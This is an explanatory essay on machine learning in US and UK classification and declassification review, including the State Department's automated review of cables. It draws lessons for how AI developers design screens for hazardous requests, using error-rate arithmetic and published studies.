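# Machine Learning in Declassification Review and Its Lessons for AI Models That Screen Hazardous Requests

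## What derivative classification is, and how it resembles screening hazardous requests

In derivative classification, a person marks a document as secret by applying secrecy decisions that someone else has already made. This accounts for nearly all the secrecy markings in the United States government. Decades later, other officials review the same documents and decide which must stay closed, again by comparing text with written rules. Governments have begun to hand parts of both jobs to machine learning programs, which learn from past decisions how to sort new text.

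Companies that build AI models face a similar task. Their models should answer ordinary questions about chemistry or biology but refuse those whose answers would help somebody build a weapon, following a policy that people wrote beforehand. Records offices have worked under rules of this kind for far longer than AI companies have. How useful their experience is to an AI developer depends on how similar the two tasks are.

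### Original and derivative decisions

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the basic American rules and divides the work of classification between two groups of people. The first and much smaller group holds original classification authority, which is the power to decide that a piece of information is secret in the first place. The president or an agency head grants this power in writing. These officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and only if it falls into one of eight subject categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and weapons of mass destruction. They must also conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant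 doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

Everyone else classifies derivatively, which means that when they summarise or rework secret information, they carry its markings over into the new document. They need no original authority to do this. They often work from a classification guide, a written list of the secret facts about a subject, with a level and a duration for each. An official with the authority to classify the information originally must approve the guide in writing. Derivative classifiers must train at least once every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification, and they lose their authority to mark documents if they skip the training.

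The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, an advocacy piece from September 2026, reports that the last official count, for 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or roughly 840 derivative decisions for every original one. The count is uncertain because the agencies' data were poor, so poor that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, has published no government-wide totals since. Even with a large error in either number, derivative decisions would still far outnumber original ones.

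The order was still in force in late 2026. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), director Michael Thomas named it as the source of the current rules, and no amendment or replacement had appeared by late November.

### One memo, from the guide to the archive

Marigold is a fictional US Navy buoy that measures sea temperature. An original classification authority decides that its existence and purpose are unclassified and that its maximum working depth is Confidential for 25 years. Both decisions go into a classification guide.

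On 14 March 2012 an engineer writes a one-page memo about a buoy. The first paragraph describes what the buoy measures. The second gives its test results: it worked well at 400 metres and failed just below that. The third names the foreign harbour where the next trial will take place, a fact the engineer took from a State Department cable marked Confidential until 2022.

A derivative classifier now compares the memo with the guide. According to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018), staff at the nuclear weapons laboratory check whether a document contains information that is "in substance" the same as something the guide lists as classified. A search for the words "greatest working depth" would find nothing in the memo, but the second paragraph still reveals that depth, so the classifier marks it Confidential. The classifier marks the first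 paragraph unclassified and gives the third the same marking as the cable.

The whole page becomes Confidential. It lists the classifier's name and position, both sources and a date for declassification. The two sources have different dates, and the order requires the later one, so the memo is due to be declassified on 14 March 2037.

If the Archivist of the United States has judged the memo to be of permanent historical value, any remaining classification ends automatically on 31 December of the year the memo turns 25, whether or not anyone has looked at it. Agencies review old records before that date because any secrets in them would otherwise be declassified.

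The reviewer looks for an exemption, a legal ground for keeping all or part of the record closed. Obama's order lists nine, including revealing the identity of a human intelligence source, helping with weapons of mass destruction, and exposing current weaknesses in installations. The standard is stricter than it was at the start. In 2012, it was enough that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to do damage, but at 25 years, release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to cause one of the nine harms. The agency must also give a year's notice of what it wants to exempt, and an interagency panel can reject the exemption.

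The Navy scrapped Marigold long ago, and its depth limit fits none of the nine grounds for exemption. The paragraph about the harbour concerns the State Department, so it goes there on referral. If the department doesn't give a final answer within a year of a referral from the National Declassification Center, the archive office that coordinates referrals, its claim lapses too. If an exemption had applied, the memo could ordinarily have stayed classified until it was 50 years old.

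Privacy law and other statutes may still bar the release of a declassified record. British officials check for all such grounds in a single process called sensitivity review. Under the Public Records Act, government departments select records for permanent preservation and transfer them to the National Archives by the time the records are 20 years old. Before the transfer, departmental reviewers look for anything covered by an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. National security is one exemption, but much of the work concerns personal details, information given in confidence, and remarks that could damage relations with another country. A file can fail the review even if it never had a classification marking. A department that wants to keep something closed must apply for permission, and an independent advisory council examines the application. British reviewers have less guidance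 than American derivative classifiers, because no guide lists in advance which embarrassing remarks about ambassadors are still sensitive.

### The separate rules for nuclear information

The executive order does not cover information about nuclear weapons, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, administered by the Department of Energy. The central category in the department's current regulations, the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), is Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have since removed from the category. The people who mark documents under these rules also work from guides. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that introduced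 the current regulations, changed their title from Restricted Data Classifier to Restricted Data Derivative Classifier to make clear that all their decisions are derivative.

Two features set this regime apart, and both matter for AI models. First, information is secret by default. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification has ruled on it, and it is never declassified automatically after a set number of years. Second, the regime covers more information. The executive order covers only information that the government owns or controls, but the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary may rule that something private people worked out without a government contract is Restricted Data. An AI model's dangerous knowledge comes largely from published text and whatever the model can infer from it, so in that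 respect hazard screening resembles the nuclear rules more than the rules that governed the Marigold memo.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would make these rules expire five years after it takes effect unless the department extends them, but the Act itself would remain. The document was due to take effect on 13 July 2026, subject to withdrawal if the department received significant objections before then.

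### From people to programs

The American military now wants machine help with the marking itself. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force asked companies in late August 2026 what they could offer for an Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME, saying that marking by hand slows data sharing. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), a post on the Public Interest Declassification Board's blog, records that the board, an advisory body on secrecy, considered a briefing about ACME. Two weeks later, Federal News Network published *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), which it filed under the ACME name. The State Department already uses machine learning to review its old cables for declassification.

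The executive order limits automation by requiring each derivative marking to identify the person who applied it. A program may propose a marking, but a person must be accountable for it.

Records officers use "classifier" to mean a trained person who signs off on decisions, while engineers use it to mean a program that sorts inputs into classes. Below, "derivative classifier" always means the person, and "screening model" means a program that sorts text into sensitive or not, or hazardous or not.

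AI developers combine several methods, together called a hazard gatekeeper, to keep dangerous requests from getting dangerous answers. The gatekeeper begins with a written policy in which company staff, often with outside specialists, set down which kinds of help the model must not give and usually which related kinds it should. For example, the model may explain how a vaccine works but not how to make a pathogen spread more easily.

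Refusal training comes next. Developers show the model many requests paired with the responses the policy calls for, or let it try out responses and reward the ones that fit the policy. The training adjusts the model's weights until it usually refuses, or answers only in part, when the policy calls for that. Some developers also train a model to reason about the policy before it replies. In either case, the model that writes the answer also makes the decision, and there is no separate official to consult.

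Screening models add a second check outside the main model. One reads the user's request, often along with the earlier conversation, before any answer goes out. Another reads the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway. Each scores how likely the text is to be hazardous, and if the score exceeds the developer's threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for further checks. The training examples may come from an AI model that has been given the policy, which lets developers retrain the screen when the policy changes.

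So the hazard policy corresponds roughly to the classification guide, the people who write it correspond to the original classification authority, and the refusal training and screening models do the derivative work. The analogy is loose in places. A guide mostly lists particular facts, such as the depth of a certain buoy, while a hazard policy has to describe whole kinds of help, including help with things nobody has thought of yet. A derivative classifier also reviews a finished document, whereas a gatekeeper that reads only the request has seconds to judge an answer that hasn't been written yet.

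### Counting the errors

Any screen can go wrong in two ways. It can let through a sensitive or hazardous item (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose a program screens 1,000 documents, of which 100 are truly sensitive.

| | Truly sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 (false alarms) | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 (misses) | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

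Prevalence is the share of all items that are sensitive (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of sensitive items that the screen flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive (80 of 170, or 47%). The false omission rate is the share of cleared items that are sensitive (20 of 830, or about 2.4%).

The last two figures depend heavily on prevalence. If the same program, with the same error rates, reviews a pile with only 10 sensitive documents in 1,000, it finds 8, misses 2 and raises 99 false alarms. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to about 7% and the false omission rate to about 0.2%. The false omission rate falls because there are fewer sensitive documents to miss, even though the program is no better. A program that cleared the whole pile unread would have a false omission rate of just 1%, with a recall of zero. A low false omission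 rate therefore means little unless we know how many of the documents were sensitive.

False alarms can be a bigger problem for a model that screens hazardous requests. If one request in 10,000 were hazardous, this program would stop 80 hazardous requests in every million, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. A developer in that position needs a false alarm rate far below the 10% that a records office might tolerate.

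Such figures need careful interpretation, as a real case shows. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton trained several programs to recover the original secrecy level of declassified US documents. Language models did best, particularly DeBERTa, with a recall of over 70% on Top Secret documents. Older methods found fewer of these but had similar overall accuracy, because Top Secret documents were a small minority and a program can score well while missing many of them. Up to three in ten Top Secret documents got the wrong label, but that label may have been Secret, a much smaller mistake than releasing the document. Gelbard and Hamilton also caution that they had little training data, that the human labels were themselves uncertain, and that old classification stamps can survive in the scanned text,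 where a program might read off the answer.

### Six conditions for carrying lessons across

A finding about reviewing records applies to screening hazardous requests only if the two tasks share certain features. Six of these features matter most. The tasks may share some but not others, so a lesson about thresholds may apply even if one about human reviewers does not.

1. There is a settled right answer. Recall and precision assume that somebody knows which items are truly sensitive. For the depth of the Marigold buoy the guide comes close to settling it. Where two trained people would mark the same page differently, a program that learns from their decisions learns the disagreement as well.

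2. Error rates in tests predict error rates in use. This requires test items that resemble what the screen will later meet, in subject and style as well as in prevalence.

3. The two errors compare in cost. Every screen trades misses against false alarms. A balance that suits an archive will suit an AI model only if a miss is worse than a false alarm by something like the same margin in both places.

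4. A person catches the machine's mistakes. An archive can tolerate a mediocre program if a reviewer reads behind it and corrects it. That holds only if the reviewer really does disagree with the program when it is wrong, and a gatekeeper that answers in seconds may have no reviewer at all.

5. Nobody wrote the text to beat the screen. The engineer of 2012 had no wish to slip the buoy's depth past the derivative classifier. Some of the people who type requests into an AI model want exactly that, and can try again with other words when the first attempt fails.

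6. The decision turns on the text and not on who asks. Once the memo is open, anyone may read it, so the reviewer need not wonder about the reader. A question about the lethal dose of a drug may come from a nurse or from a poisoner, in identical words.

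## Whether there is a right answer for the machine to learn

The first of the six conditions was that a settled right answer exists. To find one, engineers can train a screening model on documents that officials have already marked, so that it learns to tell the secret ones from the rest, or they can build a program that applies the written rules. Each method passes different faults on to the resulting program.

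### Past decisions and written rules

Most published research trains programs on past decisions, because these are plentiful and nobody has to explain them. But the program also learns the mistakes and habits of the officials who made those decisions. If derivative classifiers in the Navy had marked every memo about buoys Confidential out of caution, a program trained on their work would do the same. It would also score very well in tests, because the test documents would carry the same cautious markings.

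Labels that apply to whole documents can also mislead a program. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016), a study of leaked American diplomatic cables, followed official practice and gave each document the highest label on any of its paragraphs. In the same way, one paragraph about working depth made the whole Marigold memo Confidential. A program trained on whole documents would get the memo's harmless paragraph about sea temperature under that label too, and may learn that sea temperature is secret.

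Old markings can also survive inside the text. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured how these markings affect automated sorting, using cables from the WikiLeaks collection. On the raw text, a simple program that weighs individual words sorted 99.0% of cables correctly into sensitive and non-sensitive. The researchers then deleted leftover markings, such as the "(C)" that opens a Confidential paragraph, and built a clean set of 16,000 cables. On that set, the same method got 86.3% right, and the best program they tried, a language model called BERT, got 89.1%.

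A program built from the written rules avoids these problems but has the same gaps as the rules. Someone has to translate a phrase like "could reasonably be expected to damage national security" into terms a machine can apply, and the people who use such phrases every day may never have had to spell them out. The Pentagon has tried to do this. ExecutiveGov's *J.D. Smith* reports that the head of a Pentagon declassification division called the mapping of "business rules" to language-understanding models the big breakthrough of a recent study. *Data Security, Fully Baked* (Krakower, 2024) reports that a University of Maryland laboratory looked for ways to simplify classification guidelines by testing an AI tool on two million recipes, which are also step-by-step procedures. Gelbard and Hamilton, who trained their models only on past markings, suggested letting future models look up the official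 guides.

AI developers mix the two methods when they train a screen on examples that another model has labelled according to the developers' written policy. The screen inherits both the gaps in the policy and the way the labelling model applied it. Whichever method engineers choose, they need a set of correct answers to test the program against, and people normally supply those answers.

### Nearly a million cables from the 1970s

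Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, trained models on past decisions at a much larger scale. They used State Department cables from 1973 to 1978, which the National Archives has released with their original markings (Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or unclassified). After dropping cables with missing text or keywords, they had 981,083.

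The program could use only what an official would have known before sending the cable. That meant the words of the message, the subject line, the sender and recipient, the responsible office and two sets of filing keywords. The researchers turned each of these into word counts, tried twelve standard algorithms, and combined the seven best into a weighted vote. They tested the result on cables held back from training.

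The study's main result is that the program found 90% of classified cables with under 11% false positives. "Classified" here includes Limited Official Use, which is not one of the three secrecy levels. "False positives" means the share of flagged cables that officials had left unclassified, so the program's precision was 89%. The program flagged about 19% of all unclassified cables, and this figure is higher because 62% of the cables in the set carried some kind of restriction. In a set of 1,000 documents with 100 sensitive ones, a program with the same error rates would flag 90 sensitive documents and 171 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 34%.

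The results also depended on how clearly the government had defined each category. Limited Official Use had almost no definition. When the researchers left those cables out, so that the program only had to separate unclassified cables from Confidential and Secret ones, accuracy rose from 87% to 93%. They doubted that any method could identify the Limited Official Use cables reliably. Secret cables were hard to separate from all the others because they were rare, and the program found only 62% of them. Accuracy on that task was nearly 97%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored almost 94%, since only about 6% of the cables were Secret.

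When the researchers read the cables on which the program and the officials disagreed, they found that hundreds of the unclassified cables the program rated most likely to be secret had the wrong marking in the database. One described Japanese sensitivity about American inspection of nuclear facilities, and its text showed that it had originally been Confidential. Other cables had arrived in Washington as Secret and gone out again to another post as unclassified. Still others had never been classified, but experts with security clearances said they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One of these passed on what a confidential informant in Cyprus had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the president's son. All of these cables counted as false alarms in the published scores, although the program was arguably right.

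Souza and colleagues say they also found many cases of overclassification, but the examples they describe are mostly of underclassification. One possible example of overclassification is a cable marked Secret about a week's hotel booking in Egypt for two men, who would be met on arrival. It looks absurdly overclassified unless the men were on a sensitive mission, which can't be determined from the text.

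Reading the disagreements is a good way to find suspicious markings, but it can't produce an error rate for the officials, because nobody checks the cases where the program learned to make the same mistake as an official. The set was also missing the text of some electronic messages, including 22% of those marked Secret, compared with 6.5% of those marked unclassified or Limited Official Use.

### British files and White House memos

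British sensitivity reviewers have no guide that lists the secrets, and programs trained on their decisions have done much worse. *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review*, by McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues, covers two exemptions, for information that could damage international relations and for personal information. Seventeen assessors, twelve of them experienced reviewers from government departments, judged 1,111 records and found 104 sensitive for international relations and 86 for personal information. A program that used word counts caught about 30% of the first group and 56% of the second, and only a little over a third of its flags were right. Adding a risk score for each country a record mentioned barely changed the result.

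*Enhancing Sensitivity Classification with Semantic Features using Word Embeddings*, by McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, describes a later experiment on 3,801 records, of which 502 (13.2%) fell under one or both exemptions. They added longer runs of words, as well as word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. Their best program had a recall of 72% and a precision of 27%. These figures imply roughly 1,330 flagged records, of which 363 were sensitive, and 139 misses, which made up about 5.6% of the records the program cleared.

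The program had far fewer examples to learn from than Souza's, which must explain some of the gap, but the task itself probably explains more. Secret cables tend to be about certain subjects, such as arms control talks, and a subject is often recognizable from the words used. McDonald and colleagues argue that sensitivity in international relations depends on "who said what about whom". An ambassador's unflattering remark about a minister uses much the same words as a newspaper's. Consistent with this, the embeddings helped most with records that recounted conversations.

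The American Freedom of Information Act has a similar exemption, the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold officials' internal discussions. A passage must be predecisional, meaning that it comes before a decision, and deliberative, meaning that it gives advice or opinions and not just facts. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) tested whether programs could recognise such passages in the Clinton White House files of two advisers, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. Lawyers marked each paragraph, and the researchers scored the programs by F1, a single figure that balances recall and precision.

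When the training and test paragraphs came from the same adviser's files and the same lawyer had marked them, the best programs scored between 70% and 83%. Programs trained on Kagan's files and tested on Rice's all scored below 60%, even when the same lawyer had marked both sets. The researchers then took out the paragraphs that any reader would clear at a glance, such as headers and signatures. After that, in the cases they report, no program tested on a new adviser's files or a new lawyer's markings did better than flagging every paragraph.

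Baron and colleagues also tried a crude version of the written-rules method. The lead author, a specialist in this area of law, could apply the rule but couldn't write it down as a list of words. Before marking anything, he chose twelve words that he expected to indicate privilege, including "recommendation", "proposal" and "candid". A search for them found only about 30% to 40% of the privileged paragraphs. Only one of the twelve, "option", was among the twenty words that one trained program had relied on most as signs of privilege.

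Language models can be given the rule in plain English, which ought to make for a fairer test. *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (Baron, Rollings and Oard, 2023) found that ChatGPT-3.5 was no more accurate than the trained programs. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested newer models on 4,502 sentences from the same documents. When asked only whether each sentence was deliberative, Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on an office computer, found 46% of the privileged sentences, with a precision of 71%. When the prompt explained the two-part legal test and told the model to work through it in steps, recall rose to 75% and precision fell to 54%. Adding five worked examples of sentences that the model had earlier got wrong raised recall to 80%.

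So the written rule helped the small model find more, but it also caused more false alarms. It didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. Asked the plain question, Gemini had a recall of 81% and a precision of 55%, and it did slightly worse on both when given the rule. BERT, trained on the lawyers' labels in an earlier study, had lower recall (71%) but much higher precision (73%). Both newer models were cheap and well behind the best of late 2026, and stronger models may do better.

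The last column of this table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often each program flagged harmless text. Unlike precision, this rate doesn't depend on prevalence.

| Study | Text | Share sensitive | Recall | Precision | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souza and colleagues | US cables from the 1970s | 62% | 90% | 89% | 19% |
| Zainab and colleagues | Leaked US cables (BERT) | 52% | 87% | 92% | 8% |
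| McDonald and colleagues | UK government records | 13% | 72% | 27% | 29% |
| Larooij and Graus | White House sentences (best small-model method) | 29% | 80% | 54% | 27% |

Programs do best on the cables, where officials applied markings that had some definition, and results there are still improving. In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined several models so that the system read the end of a long cable as well as the beginning, and raised recall on the leaked cables from 87% to 94%. But both of these 2026 studies treat the officials' markings as the truth, which is a generous assumption given what Souza and colleagues found in the older cables. Using the markings this way also required some arbitrary choices. The studies count Limited Official Use as sensitive but not For Official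 Use Only, although neither is a secrecy level.

### How well people agree

A program that learns from people can't be more consistent than they are, so the scores above need a human figure beside them. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study by Baron, Sayed and Oard, two lawyers independently judged whether 447 paragraphs were exempt. They agreed on 372, or 83%. Given how often each of them marked a paragraph exempt, chance alone would have produced about 50%, so kappa was (0.832 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497), or 0.67. The British assessors agreed less. In the first Glasgow experiment, kappa was 0.55 for 150 records that two people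 judged, and a related measure was 0.44 for 50 records that four people judged. McDonald and colleagues point out that nobody knows the figure for ordinary paper review, because normally only one person judges each record.

One lawyer marked 229 paragraphs exempt and the other only 166, and the stricter lawyer wanted to withhold in 69 of their 75 disagreements. If the stricter lawyer's marks are treated as correct, the other lawyer had a precision of 96% but a recall of just 70%, which would be a poor score for a machine. The F1 between the two lawyers was 81%. The best program trained on the stricter lawyer's marks scored 82% against them, with the advantage of having learned from that lawyer's other decisions in the same files. Still, it agreed with one expert about as closely as another expert did, and a higher score might only have meant that it was copying that lawyer's particular habits.

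When the two lawyers met, they found that many of their disputes concerned talking points, the notes that officials prepare for a public appearance. Two federal court decisions from 2018 conflict on whether these are privileged, and the lawyers had read the unsettled rule in two ways. Once they noticed this, they could pick one. They agreed on a final answer for all 447 paragraphs, so most of their disagreement was not random error.

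Nothing comparable exists for secrecy markings. Souza and colleagues complained in 2016 that they had yet to see a controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. The closest they could find was the review of Hillary Clinton's emails. Clinton and her aides had treated the messages on her private server as unclassified, and later reviewers decided that 6.9% contained classified information. If the reviewers were right, that figure is the false omission rate. Recall can't be calculated, because nobody reviewed the messages that the same people had correctly kept on secure systems. Souza and colleagues also doubt that the reviewers' opinion should count as the truth, since Clinton's staff were arguably just as expert.

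Audits of finished work give rougher evidence. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office examined records that agencies had pulled back from the open shelves of the National Archives. In a sample of 1,353, it judged that 64% clearly should stay classified, 24% clearly should not and 12% were questionable. Agencies had gone back to these records specifically to look for secrets, yet about a quarter of the withdrawals were mistakes by the auditors' standard. The Department of Energy has found the opposite error. Since the late 1990s it has checked records that other agencies had already declassified, and some of them contained nuclear weapons information.

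### What the text leaves out

Some archivists think there is a more basic problem than careless marking. *Archives and AI*, a survey by Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021), reports Moss's 2017 argument that a document's subject doesn't determine whether it is sensitive, because that depends on the context in which people produced it and will use it. If so, two identical pages could have different right answers, and no program that sees only the page could get both right.

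The name of the foreign harbour in the Marigold memo's third paragraph is Confidential only because a State Department cable says so, and nothing in the memo shows this. McDonald (2019), in *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, adds that a reviewer often has to judge what would happen if the information came out. Since 2016, American law has let an agency withhold a passage under the deliberative process privilege only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would cause harm. Baron, Sayed and Oard left this test out of their experiment because the answer depends on agency policy and current events, which aren't in the document. The labels on Larooij and Graus's sentences don't even depend on the rest of the page. The programs in both studies therefore had an easier task than a real reviewer has.

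McDonald accepts most of this and replies that text classification works anyway. People who discuss confidential matters write in certain ways, to certain colleagues, about certain countries, and a program can learn those patterns without understanding why they matter. Souza and colleagues found that the sender and recipient alone were enough to identify 95% of the restricted cables, although a third of the flagged cables were false alarms. Engineers can also supply some of the missing context, for example by letting the program search State Department cables, where it would find the one about the harbour.

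The reply is convincing for typical documents but much weaker for the hotel booking, which looks like any other. Searching more files won't help when the deciding fact isn't in any of them. A reviewer can only guess how a foreign government will react to an old insult. The right answer also changes with time. A program trained on the original markings of the 1970s cables learns what was secret then, but a reviewer decades later has to decide whether the cables can be released now.

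### Whether hazard policies are more settled

Hazard policies have some advantages here. A single company writes the policy and can change it as soon as two people read it differently. The lawyers settled the question of talking points for their own purposes in one meeting, while the courts had left it open. A developer can also write new examples of what it wants instead of relying on the markings of thousands of officials who never recorded their reasons. Many of the relevant facts are also physical. Whether a set of instructions would produce a nerve agent doesn't depend on diplomatic relations, so the right answer for such a request is about as firm as the one for the Marigold buoy's working depth.

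The right answer gets less firm as the requests get more ordinary. Suppose somebody asks how to store a chemical used in both pesticides and weapons. The policy has to limit how much help is allowed, and a person applying it must guess how much closer the answer would bring an attacker to a weapon, given what is already in textbooks. This is the foreseeable-harm test again, and two competent chemists could easily disagree. In such cases, a hazard policy is more like British sensitivity review than a classification guide.

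Labels that an AI model generates from the policy may hide the problem. They will be fairly consistent because one model produced them all. Like the imaginary Navy program, a screen trained on them will score well against more labels from the same source.

The first condition therefore holds better for clearly dangerous requests than for most government records, but there is no good reason to think the same of borderline requests. To estimate how many requests are borderline, developers could have two specialists separately label the same few hundred requests, as the two lawyers did with records, then calculate kappa and examine the disagreements. If kappa were near the British assessors' 0.55, a screen with a reported recall of 99% would mainly have learned to agree with whoever wrote its labels.

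## Error rates in the State Department's automated review of cables

Researchers tested most of the programs described so far on past decisions, and the results did not affect whether any record was released. In 2023, however, the State Department began using a screening model in its yearly review of 25-year-old diplomatic cables. In the first year, it declassified about four in five cables based on the model's output. The department has also published enough counts for outsiders to calculate some error rates that it did not publish.

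### Training and the two thresholds

Eric Stein, the official who proposed the project, explained the reasoning to a federal advisory committee in September 2023. Each year reviewers went through about 100,000 cables one at a time and declassified 98% to 99% of them. Stein wanted to move some of those reviewers to other work, according to the meeting transcript (Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023). Jeffery Charlston, who headed the review division, wrote in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association that the annual volume would exceed 650,000 cables by 2030.

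In October 2022 a team that included five data scientists began training a model on the cables from 1995 and 1996. Human reviewers had marked each of these cables in 2020 and 2021, either for declassification or as exempt. The model learned which features of a cable went with each decision. Stein told the committee that the team had assumed the human decisions were perfect, and called this a risk.

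The team then tested the model on cables from 1997, which reviewers had gone through by hand in 2022. The first results were poor; Stein remembered an accuracy of 50% to 60%. Some of the trouble came from the data rather than the model, including messy names for embassies and consulates. The team cleaned these up and kept trying.

The model gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means that the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means that it resembles those they exempted. State uses two thresholds rather than a single cutoff at 0.5, which would require the model to classify every cable, even one that scored 0.49. In the version that officials show to audiences, the model clears cables that score below 0.10, exempts those above 0.90 and leaves the rest, known as the unsure band, to human reviewers.

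The 0.10 seems to be only an illustration. In the actual test, the unsure band ran from 0.01 to 0.90, according to the State Department's slides for the same meeting, *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). The model therefore cleared a cable only if it looked almost entirely harmless, which makes sense for an agency that fears releasing a secret more than causing a needless delay.

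### What happened with the 1997 cables

The slides give the full results, which this table rearranges.

| Model's decision | Cables | Reviewers had decided the same | Reviewers had decided the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 (99.29%) | 346 |
| Exempt | 883 | 719 (81.43%) | 164 |
| No decision | 28,433 | – | – |
| Total | 78,023 | | |

The model made decisions on 49,590 cables, 64% of the total, and matched the reviewers on 98.97% of those. State compared this with a baseline of 96.53%, the score a program would get by declassifying everything, because reviewers had exempted only 3.47% of the cables.

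This comparison overstates the model's advantage. The baseline covers all 78,023 cables, while the 98.97% covers only the 49,590 that the model was confident about, which were easier. Just 1,065 of those were exempt (346 that the model cleared and 719 that it caught). A program that cleared all 49,590 without reading them would have scored 97.85%, so the model's advantage over no review was about one percentage point.

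With so few exempt cables, recall is more informative than accuracy. State published no recall figure, but it can be calculated from the counts. Of the 1,065 exempt cables that the model classified, it caught 719, a recall of 68%, and cleared the other 346. About 2,700 cables in the whole test were exempt, so roughly 1,640 must have fallen in the unsure band. If reviewers caught all of those, the model and the reviewers together would have found 87% of the exempt cables.

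The unsure band was useful because about one in 17 of its cables was exempt, compared with one in 141 among those the model cleared. The scores aren't probabilities, since every cable the model exempted had scored above 0.90 but reviewers found only 81% of them exempt.

Among the cables it decided, the model wrongly cleared 346 and wrongly exempted 164, so it erred more often towards release than towards secrecy. Charlston nonetheless called it "overprotective" because of the 81% figure, and a member of the advisory committee also took the error rates to mean that it leaned towards secrecy. The error rate for exemptions looks so much worse only because the model exempted so few cables. Reviewers also read every cable that the model marks for exemption but only a sample of those it clears, so outside the unsure band the human check mostly corrects wrongful exemptions and leaves most wrongful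 clearances uncorrected.

Jason Baron, lead author on the study of White House memos, raised this worry with Stein at the meeting. Baron said that a model that is 98% accurate makes 20,000 errors in a million documents, and that it wasn't clear how many of them would be in the group that people only sample. In the 1997 test, about two-thirds of the errors were in that group. Stein agreed that a wrongly released secret could turn up any day, but he asked whether the department should stop releasing anything and pointed out that people make mistakes too.

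He had some evidence for this. David Kirby, who managed the department's electronic archive, said that the team took the cables on which the model and the original reviewer disagreed back to reviewers, who in many cases sided with the model. Kirby gave no count. If the reviewers had sided with the model in half the disagreements in each direction, its recall on the cables it decided would rise from 68% to 82%. But they knew what the model had decided, which may have swayed them.

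Critics outside government also doubted the original decisions. In a 2023 post, *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program*, the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, asked whether the model had learned from first decisions or from decisions that had survived an appeal. Agencies release more on appeal about a third of the time, and an interagency panel overrules their declassification decisions 70% of the time. A model trained on first decisions could therefore learn to withhold material that would be released on appeal. However, those rates come from decisions that someone chose to contest, so reviewers' exemptions of ordinary cables are probably wrong less often. Any of the 346 apparent misses that reviewers had wrongly exempted were cables that State could safely have released.

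### The 1998 cables and the quality checks

The 1998 cables were the first that the model handled before reviewers had gone through them all. According to Charlston, staff reviewed a sample by hand in March 2023, and the data scientists used it to retrain the model for new topics and newly sensitive material. The model then scored all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It cleared 72,891 (60%), exempted 1,427 (1%) and made no decision on 47,218 (39%).

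The State Department had no complete human review to compare against, so it had to estimate the errors from samples. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the department's data scientists, describes two rounds of checks.

| | Cables checked | Agreement expected | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, before retraining | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
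| Exempted, before retraining | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Cleared, after retraining | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Exempted, after retraining | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

Reviewers read all 1,427 cables that the model had exempted and about 2% of those it had cleared. They objected to only one or two of the clearances. The team used the results to retrain the model and ran it again on the same year's cables. This time it cleared 91% of the cables and exempted 1%, and only 8% were left uncertain.

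That large change is risky because most of the newly cleared cables must have come from the band where the model was uncertain. In the 1997 test, a cable in that band was about eight times as likely to be exempt as one the model had cleared. A model can also become more confident without becoming more accurate, so the later check of cleared cables matters more than the earlier one. In the later check, reviewers objected to about ten of the 2,037 cables, several times the earlier rate but still within what the team expected.

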